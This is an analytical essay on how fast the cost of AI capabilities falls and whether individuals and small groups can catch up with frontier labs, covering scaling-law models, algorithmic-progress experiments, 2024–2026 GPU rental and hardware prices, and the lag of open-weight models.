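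The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. Some of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins, and one reader pointed out that investors' subsidies could also be holding prices down. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year for frontier models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

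None of these figures measures how quickly training gets cheaper. A developer can spend more in total on training to produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. It can do this by training the model on far more text than its size would normally justify, or by distilling a larger model into it. Users of GPT-5.6 Luna also don't have its parameters, so OpenAI can refuse them service.

The running cost matters more to a builder who adapts a released model, especially one who wants to run thousands of copies. But a benchmark question is much easier to price than a finished piece of work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of open-ended work to fall far more slowly, because that cost includes failed attempts and checking the results.

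### Why small budgets might catch up

Cheaper training helps the labs as well as small teams, so it doesn't by itself close the gap between them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gap will close anyway, because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares two developers. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on a training run every year. The leader also starts with $1,000 but multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. For both, chip performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

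The measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of text. More exactly, it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a model trained with effective compute C, they use

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below it however much compute goes into training. Both developers start with 10²⁰ FLOP, which makes the gap after t years

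gap = 1070 × [(3.9ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

The gap grows for 3.3 years and then shrinks. The leader can't go below 1.7, so its lead can't exceed the meek developer's distance from 1.7, which shrinks as chips and algorithms improve. This limit is like the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe for recognising handwritten digits, except that the leader approaches 1.7 gradually. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap grows for about ten years.

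How much does a small gap in loss matter? Gundlach and colleagues borrow a test from Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who asked how much human text an ideal judge would need before deciding, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the gap. The same formula applies to biased coins. An ideal judge needs about 7 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair one, and about 13,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time. Applied to the two developers, it gives:

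| Year | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Tokens the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 14 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 79 |

The number of tokens an ideal judge needs to tell the models apart rises over time, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a sign that the models become hard to distinguish. But even in year 15 the judge needs less than a paragraph. A human reader would need far more, since the ideal judge knows the exact probability each model gives to every token. Still, the equations show only that the gap is shrinking, not that it is too small to matter.

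Small differences in reliability per step become large differences in success on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes five steps in a row 95% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Over a hundred steps, the success rates fall to 37% and 0.6%. Gundlach and colleagues find a milder version of this effect when they convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers. Since an AGI has to carry out long projects without help, a small builder may have to wait much longer than one would estimate from loss alone.

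Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. Very little text depends on arithmetic, for example, so learning arithmetic barely changes the average. They are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, or to training on text that AI systems generate. The floor of 1.7 comes from predicting what people have written, and a system that learns by trying things can go beyond what people have done. AlphaZero, for example, became better than any human at Go and chess by playing against itself. So the equations are a better guide to whether a small builder can imitate human writing than to whether one can match a lab's AGI.

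The evidence from real models is mixed. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best available. But when Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or even grow. The price comparison mostly measures access to models that large developers trained, which helps a small builder only as long as those developers keep sharing them.

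### What would AGI cost at first?

Applying any of this to AGI requires a starting cost, and estimates of it differ enormously. Barnett and Besiroglu used their test to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model whose scientific papers judges couldn't tell from an expert's. They reasoned that such a model must be as good as the expert at whatever writing the papers requires. A commonly cited result is 10³⁵ FLOP, a billion times the largest training runs of 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $140 quadrillion.

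At threefold a year, $140 quadrillion falls to $1 million in 23 years, if the trend lasts that long. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, which turns the estimate into a forecast, includes a limit on algorithmic progress. If chips can become at most 250 times cheaper per operation and algorithms at most 10,000 times more efficient, the price never falls below $56 billion, which no small builder could afford. The rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI starts from progress in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year with an 80% interval from 1.8 to 6, and adjusts it for more general AI using an internal poll.

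The 10³⁵ FLOP figure is probably much too high for AGI in general, because it assumes that AI keeps learning from text as inefficiently as today's language models do. Human scientists become experts without reading billions of papers. The central brain-based estimate is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundred billion times lower and which a small group could almost afford. At a threefold fall each year, it would take 23 years to get from the higher figure to the lower one. While the starting point is this uncertain, better measurements of the rate can't settle when small builders could train an AGI.

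### Is it still dangerous to arrive later?

If large developers nearly always reach a given capability first, the world has some time to prepare. Gundlach and colleagues call this a "governance window", during which regulators have only a few organisations to watch and trusted developers can work out safety procedures. They also suggest that a safe organisation could help by investing heavily, since a larger lead would give it more time for safety research.

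In the worked example, a small group catches up after 4.2 years. If the cost fell sixtyfold a year, it would catch up in about 13 months. The window could also be shorter than the cost figures imply, because developers may not discover a dangerous capability until after the model is widely available, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Some specialised models need so little compute that there is no window at all. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $140 of compute at $2 per H100-hour. They worry that similar tools could help design biological weapons.

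The kind of attack determines what defenders can do with the time. In a direct contest, a small advantage can be decisive, as when one trading firm is slightly faster than another. Software security is partly like this, so a lab's stronger models are useful for defending it. Pilz and colleagues add that even if models stop improving, a large developer can run many more copies of them, and run them faster. If an AGI appears four years late, most of its targets might already be well protected.

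Other attacks depend on a system's absolute ability. If designing a deadly toxin takes a certain level of skill, a small builder's system becomes dangerous once it reaches that level, however good other systems are. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They also cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the balance between attack and defence varies greatly between military technologies and that missiles probably favour the attacker.

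Cryptography is a useful comparison. The US government largely controlled it until the 1970s, partly because it required expensive machines. Academic researchers then published powerful new methods, and by the early 1990s personal computers could run them. Within another decade most of the government's controls had failed. The result was mostly good, because encryption protects the people who use it. If cheap computers had helped codebreakers more than codemakers, the same spread would have exposed banks, governments and everyone's private messages. The comparison is imperfect because encryption doesn't require a training run, so governments had no equivalent of a giant data centre to watch.

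AGI could help with both attack and defence, but defenders have to protect every field, while an attacker can choose one. A lead of several years in software security would therefore be little help against an engineered disease.

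## Experiments on whether better algorithms help small-scale training

The cost models assume that a better training method saves every developer the same share of compute. The meek-models equations, for example, give a developer with $1,000 and one with $200 billion the same 2.8-fold gain each year. Two groups of researchers have tested this assumption by training small language models with older and newer methods.

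Both groups measure progress as compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to reach the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If the old method needs 6×10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2×10¹⁸, the gain is 3. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse.

### How one improvement can be worth 2× or 1,000×

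The gain can change with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of an improvement worth 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000× at 10²⁵. Two simple curves produce those numbers. Let C be training compute, and let excess loss be the loss above the floor that no model can get below:

old method: excess loss = 100 × C^(−0.1)

new method: excess loss = 237 × C^(−0.127)

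| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's excess loss | New method's excess loss | Extra compute the old method needs to match the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.16 | 2.95 | 2 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.68 | 45 times |
| 10²⁵ | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1,000 times |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the new method's excess loss is only 7% lower than the old method's, and the old method can match it with twice the compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method's excess loss is half the old method's. The old method's excess loss falls so slowly with compute that halving it takes about a thousand times (2¹⁰) as much.

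The new method is the same in every row, but a researcher who compared each year's largest model with the old method would still record rapid algorithmic progress as long as the models kept growing.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that something like this has happened. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

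No single part mattered much. The modern way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 1.44×, the modern procedure for adjusting parameters by 1.67×, and a better position for the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range by 1.87×. The researchers also compared the whole transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was only 7.9. The researchers attribute the gap to parts depending on one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes.

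Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover, including better data, raises the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each architecture. Excess loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's compute-efficiency advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with older components had an exponent of −0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

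The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Under the rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found a better balance, which works out to a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. The old rule wasted almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the waste grew with scale.

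Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers gave a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Their 2026 ICML abstract gives an earlier total of 6,930×.

I have little confidence in the exact total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) objects that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they tune transformers. I am more confident that the slopes differ, because the transformer's lead grew within the measured range.

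### What counts as small

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones, for whom algorithmic progress may have been no faster than progress in chips. But "small" in their experiments means 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 performs in 2.5 to 25 seconds. An individual with $10,000 can afford 7×10²¹ FLOP, over half of the compute at which they calculate the 3,360-fold gain, so anyone who trains a transformer on that budget already gets most of the benefit.

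The finding matters more for how fast costs will fall from here. A builder waiting for a fixed capability to get cheaper benefits from new inventions, better data and cheaper chips, but not from other people's larger training runs. Using the paper's earlier numbers, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows over the period, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which has already happened.

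Another invention of the same kind would give small builders a sudden gain. In the two-curve example, the new method needs only about 4×10²² FLOP to match the old method's result at 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, publishing the method would immediately cut the price of that result from $14 million to about $60,000. The labs would use the method too and move further ahead, but a small group could afford to match the old frontier.

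### Tests on small GPT-2-style models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual methods on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps. They counted how many steps a model with the new method needed to match the plain model's final loss. A model that matched it in 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. If a method never matched the plain model's final loss, they compared the two models at the best loss the method reached.

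| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (reduces waiting for memory) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token consults fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

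Sanderson and colleagues call the first three methods compute-independent, meaning that they help at every scale, and the two attention methods compute-dependent. They conclude that restricting chips would slow progress but not stop it, because people with little compute could still find and use compute-independent improvements.

The 3.5-fold gain shows that known methods help very small models, but it is weaker evidence for the classification. The combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither attention method ever beat the plain model. Multi-query attention is also an odd choice for this test because it is meant to make finished models more efficient to run. Two sizes so close together can't establish a trend, and 50,000 steps is less than a tenth of what full training takes.

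### Better data

Neither experiment tested improvements in training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that these account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold. Together they improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

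This helps small builders, who can download the same collections. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. However, the labs spend billions of dollars on private data. Public collections are also mostly different selections from the same web pages, so filtering can't keep producing gains forever.

Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a check from outside the laboratory. Byrnes discusses it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, whereas Karpathy puts the original's training cost at about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, including cheaper chips. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, guesses that this measured total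 breaks down into 6× from chips, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8× from data.

Estimates of the overall rate still disagree widely. Epoch AI's essay puts efficiency gains from all sources, including training after the initial stage, at around 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Some of that comes from distillation, where the usual accounting ignores the compute that went into the larger model. Combining each rate with chips that get 1.4 times cheaper a year gives these waits for a capability that first costs $100 million:

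| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until $1 million | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.9× (Forethought, at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP) | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 1.57× (Patel and Han, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP) | 5.8 | 11.7 |

The two lower rates come from much smaller runs than the $100 million one and leave out reinforcement learning, so they may understate small builders' chances.

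### Discovering a method and benefiting from it

Josephson (2025), one of the researchers who ran the GPT-2 experiments, claims in a commentary on them, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The main objection is that a method can help mostly at large scale and still be easy to discover in small experiments.

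The transformer supports the objection. The two models in the 2017 paper that introduced it took 3.3×10¹⁸ and 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP to train, according to Sanderson and colleagues. One H100 could do the larger run in 16 hours, for about $32. The models matched or beat rivals that had used 20 to 50 times as much compute. The inventors must also have run failed experiments, but training the final models did not require an enormous cluster.

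A series of small runs can also show that one curve is steeper than another, even if no single run shows the full gain. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Josephson reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A day on 100 H100s costs $4,800, so an individual could afford two such experiments and a small group about 200. Josephson's reply therefore applies much more to hobbyists than to a funded team.

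Small experiments can also mislead. The Chinchilla correction made little difference until models were large. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Nobody knows what share of valuable ideas small experiments would miss. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the underlying disagreement as whether better ideas and more careful experimental design can substitute for compute, or whether research eventually stalls without more compute.

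Large developers have an advantage in discovering better algorithms either way. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an organisation with more compute can also test more of the ideas that take little compute to test. Forethought adds that scale makes a good method harder to overlook. If the transformer were still unknown, even a clumsy version trained at today's scale might beat an LSTM by 100× rather than 1,000×, which is still too large a gain to miss.

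A builder who trains from scratch can use algorithms that others discover and publish, so the compute needed to discover them hardly matters. The builder still needs enough compute to benefit from them, and this matters because an algorithm that steepens the scaling curve gives the largest gains to whoever has the most compute.

Adapting a released model avoids most of both costs, because the original developer has already paid for the large-scale training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model can only learn from its successes if it sometimes succeeds. If so, someone who downloads a large model starts above a threshold that a home-trained model might never reach. The LSTM and GPT-2 experiments didn't test this.

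A small team might find the next transformer for very little money and still be unable to build AGI with it, because the method would be far more useful to a lab. Byrnes's scenario requires a method that is cheap both to find and to use. Experiments on language models can't show whether such a method exists, but Byrnes draws some support from them. He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. To him, this suggests that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding the right idea, though he calls the analogy weak evidence.

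These results also bear on the case for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Forethought argues that a cap on training runs would last longer than their threefold yearly fall in required compute implies, which weakens the case for restricting research. After ten years of threefold gains, a run at a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would achieve what originally took 6×10²⁸ FLOP. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, it would achieve what originally took 9×10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the largest runs of 2025. Neither calculation allows for a sudden discovery like the one Byrnes expects.

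## What compute individuals and small groups could afford, 2024–2026

A dollar bought more computation in 2024 and again in 2025, as forecasts of cheaper AGI usually assume it will each year. But in 2026, rents for AI chips rose and the best gaming graphics card roughly doubled in price, so small builders could afford less compute than a year earlier.

### Renting an H100

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 rental prices since 2023. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the firm's main index as a weighted average of hourly prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. Customers who commit to a full year usually pay less.

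| Period | Index, per H100-hour | Typical one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| October to December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $1.45–2.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

Short-term capacity had sold out by February 2026, so the index's steady listed prices early that year are a poor guide to the market. One-year contract prices are a better guide, and they rose about 40% between December and April. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, wider use of open models, and newly funded AI companies that all wanted chips at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise at about 30% by May and identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Small builders rent from the same market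 as the labs, so a lab that expands quickly can price them out.

Rents then fluctuated for the rest of the year. Jeong (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, puts the price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, as companies that couldn't get newer chips rented H100s instead. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals were at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures cover different sets of providers, but a hobbyist who pays the advertised price probably gets noticeably less for the money than a regular customer.

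By 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer B200 cost $9.52, more than three times as much. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the H100 was better value for such training. The B200 can also compute in a four-bit format that the H100 lacks, so it might be better value for a team that could make four-bit training work.

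A single bad year doesn't overturn the long-run trend, but the forecasts depend on that trend continuing. Under Scharre's assumptions, the cost of a given capability falls about 3.7-fold a year, so a capability that costs $100 million would cost $1 million after 3.5 years. If rents stopped falling and only algorithms improved, the cost would fall about 2.7-fold a year and take 4.6 years to reach $1 million.

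### Buying the hardware

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming card of the period, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. In August 2025 it still cost under $2,500. By September 2026 the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200, about 2.5 times the German list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gives a similar figure in dollars, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* mentions prices of $9,000.

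Cheaper cards also rose in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35% in three months. In November, Leong expected Nvidia to add up to $500 to its list prices, after AMD had already raised its own (*GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, 2026). Much of the increase comes from memory, which graphics cards need a lot of. SemiAnalysis describes the same surge in AI demand driving up the price of memory chips.

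At $5,000 each, two RTX 5090s would use up an individual's entire $10,000 budget, leaving nothing for the rest of the computer. Nvidia rates the card at roughly 210 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit training. At 40% utilisation, two cards running continuously for a year would perform about 5×10²¹ FLOP, almost exactly the amount of compute that $10,000 would buy in rented H100 time. At the August 2025 price, the same budget would have bought four cards and twice the compute.

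Desktop AI machines offer more memory for the money but less speed. Nvidia launched the DGX Spark, with 128 GB of memory, at $3,999 in October 2025. Apple's Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499 earlier that year. Both are better suited to running large models than to training them.

### What the budgets buy

$10,000 buys about 4.9×10²¹ FLOP at $2.95 an hour and the usual 4×10¹⁴ effective FLOP per second. A small group's $1 million buys 4.9×10²³ FLOP, and a small company's $20 million buys 9.8×10²⁴. These totals are about a third lower than at $2 an hour.

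The table shows the cost of renting the compute for a single successful training run of some well-known models. The compute figure for GPT-3 is OpenAI's own, and the others are estimates by Epoch AI, which marks its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | $640,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3×10²³ | $880,000 |
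| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10²⁴ | $6.8 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | $12 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | $43 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | $135 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | $1 billion |

A small group can therefore afford about one and a half times the computation used to train GPT-3, but only 1/43 of that used for GPT-4 and 1/1,000 of that used for Grok 4. Epoch AI gives no figure for later frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, so the price of that much computation has fallen about sevenfold in six years. Even including the price rise in 2026, this averages 1.4-fold a year, the same rate used in the cost models.

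Raw compute exaggerates how far behind a small builder would be, because newer models get more capability from the same amount of compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Google's small open-weight model Gemma 2 9B scores 119.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-4 took about 49 times as much compute to train. At mid-2024 rental prices, Gemma's final training run would have cost about $1.4 million, well below the $4 million that Scharre projected for matching GPT-4 that year.

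But Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation from a larger model, and the 4.3×10²³ FLOP figure excludes the compute used for that larger model. To match Gemma 2 9B, a small group would need a comparable teacher model, plus data and skill like Google's. Even if it succeeded, it would have spent nearly all its money on a model about as capable as one from 2023.

Judged only by the cost of the final training run, the small company is in a much better position. Its $20 million would cover the $12 million run for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the index and Grok 4 scores 147.4, although Grok 4 probably took more than eighty times as much compute. However, the $12 million leaves out Moonshot's other costs, and Moonshot is much bigger than a small company.

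Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation in a human upbringing is equivalent to 694,000 H100-hours. At $2.95 per H100-hour, that costs about $2 million, twice what a small group has. It would have cost $1 million at the cheapest typical one-year contract prices of December 2025 and $4 million at the index price of early 2024, so a small group's chances of affording it have depended partly on when it signed the contract. The rental price still matters much less than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate.

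Epoch AI estimates, with less confidence than usual, that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That many chips would take 12 minutes to do all the computing the small group could buy with $1 million, and about seven seconds to do what the individual could buy with $10,000.

### What cheap training runs produce

The best-documented home-made language models are far smaller than anything in the table. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 after about three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73 at current rental prices. An earlier version from October 2025 took about four hours and 4×10¹⁹ FLOP. It could hold a simple conversation and write short stories and poems, but Karpathy said talking to it was like talking to a kindergartener. It got 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would get 25%, and solved about one in twenty grade-school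 maths problems.

Hobbyists also compete to make such runs faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan began in 2024, entrants try to train a model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100s. The target is the loss that Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 reached in 45 minutes. By mid-2025 entrants had cut the time to under three minutes, which costs about $1.20 at current rental prices. A model at this level can continue a paragraph in grammatical English, but it can't reliably follow instructions or get facts right.

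The speedrun matters more as evidence of how much research an individual can afford than for the models it produces. With $10,000, one person could test ideas in more than 8,000 three-minute runs. As with other small experiments, some of the techniques that work in these runs may not help bigger models.

Individuals can't quite afford the large range of models between these toy models and GPT-3. The *Deep Ignorance* study's model took 15,632 H100-hours, which would cost $46,000 at the November price. A small group could afford about twenty runs of that size, which is enough for a serious research project.

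### Running a model at home

Running a good model costs far less than training one. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090 could run open models as good as the best models had been 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

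To get the estimate, Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best scores of models small enough for a gaming card and another through the best scores of any model, and measured the average distance between the lines. The lag depended on the test:

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
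| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on the only test based on human preferences rather than a fixed set of questions. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the lags in the other three rows.

Memory sets the limit on what a gaming card can run. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB. A model keeps a working record of the text it is dealing with, which takes about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens, and other software takes about 2 GB. That leaves 23 GB for the parameters. Developers can compress each parameter to about half a byte with a modest loss of quality, so

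largest model = 23 billion bytes ÷ 0.54 bytes per parameter ≈ 40 billion parameters

Longer texts leave less memory for the model itself. At 20,000 tokens, an ordinary length for models that reason step by step before answering, the working record grows to about 16 GB and the limit on model size falls to roughly 25 billion parameters. This matters for anyone building an agent, because an agent's log of its own actions quickly gets long.

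The August 2025 estimate also assumed a card costing under $2,500. Better small models have come out since then, but the card that runs them now costs at least twice as much.

### The largest open models

The best open-weight models are much too large for a single gaming card. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. It uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, but it may need a different 40 billion for the next, so all 744 billion have to stay in memory. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, they take up about 400 GB. Thirteen RTX 5090s would barely hold them and would cost at least $65,000.

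*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) recommends a DGX Station, Nvidia's large desktop machine, or a server with eight professional graphics cards. The 512 GB Mac Studio is a cheaper possibility, since the compressed parameters fit in its memory. It can read about 819 GB a second, and each token requires reading about 22 GB of parameters, so it could produce at most 38 tokens a second. That might be enough for one user who runs a single agent and can tolerate slow output.

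Osman, whose company helps people run models on their own hardware, predicts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. He relies partly on a study of 51 open models, which found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. Going from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months, so his forecast of about 18 months follows if the trend continues.

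This trend may not continue for every ability. In Osman's own example, Qwen 3.6 27B beats a 397-billion-parameter model from the previous Qwen generation on some coding tests, but the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. A small model has less room to store facts. An agent can look facts up, but it needs enough knowledge to identify what to look for.

Individuals and small groups can rent the hardware instead of buying it. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory and costs $23.60 an hour to rent, so an individual with $10,000 could run a compressed GLM-5.2 for almost 18 days. A small group could run nearly five of these servers for a year. Each server can handle many requests at once, so the group could run a fair number of agents, though far fewer than a lab can.

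Hosted models may be cheaper still. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that prices for using AI plunged in 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while chip rents climbed. It therefore became cheaper for a builder to use a hosted model, at least while companies were willing to sell access at those prices, but more expensive to train a model or run a private copy.

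### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models of any size lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on the Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. That day's lag is the time between the two dates.

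"Not significantly better" is an easy test for open models to pass. The researchers recalculated the scores many times with randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months.

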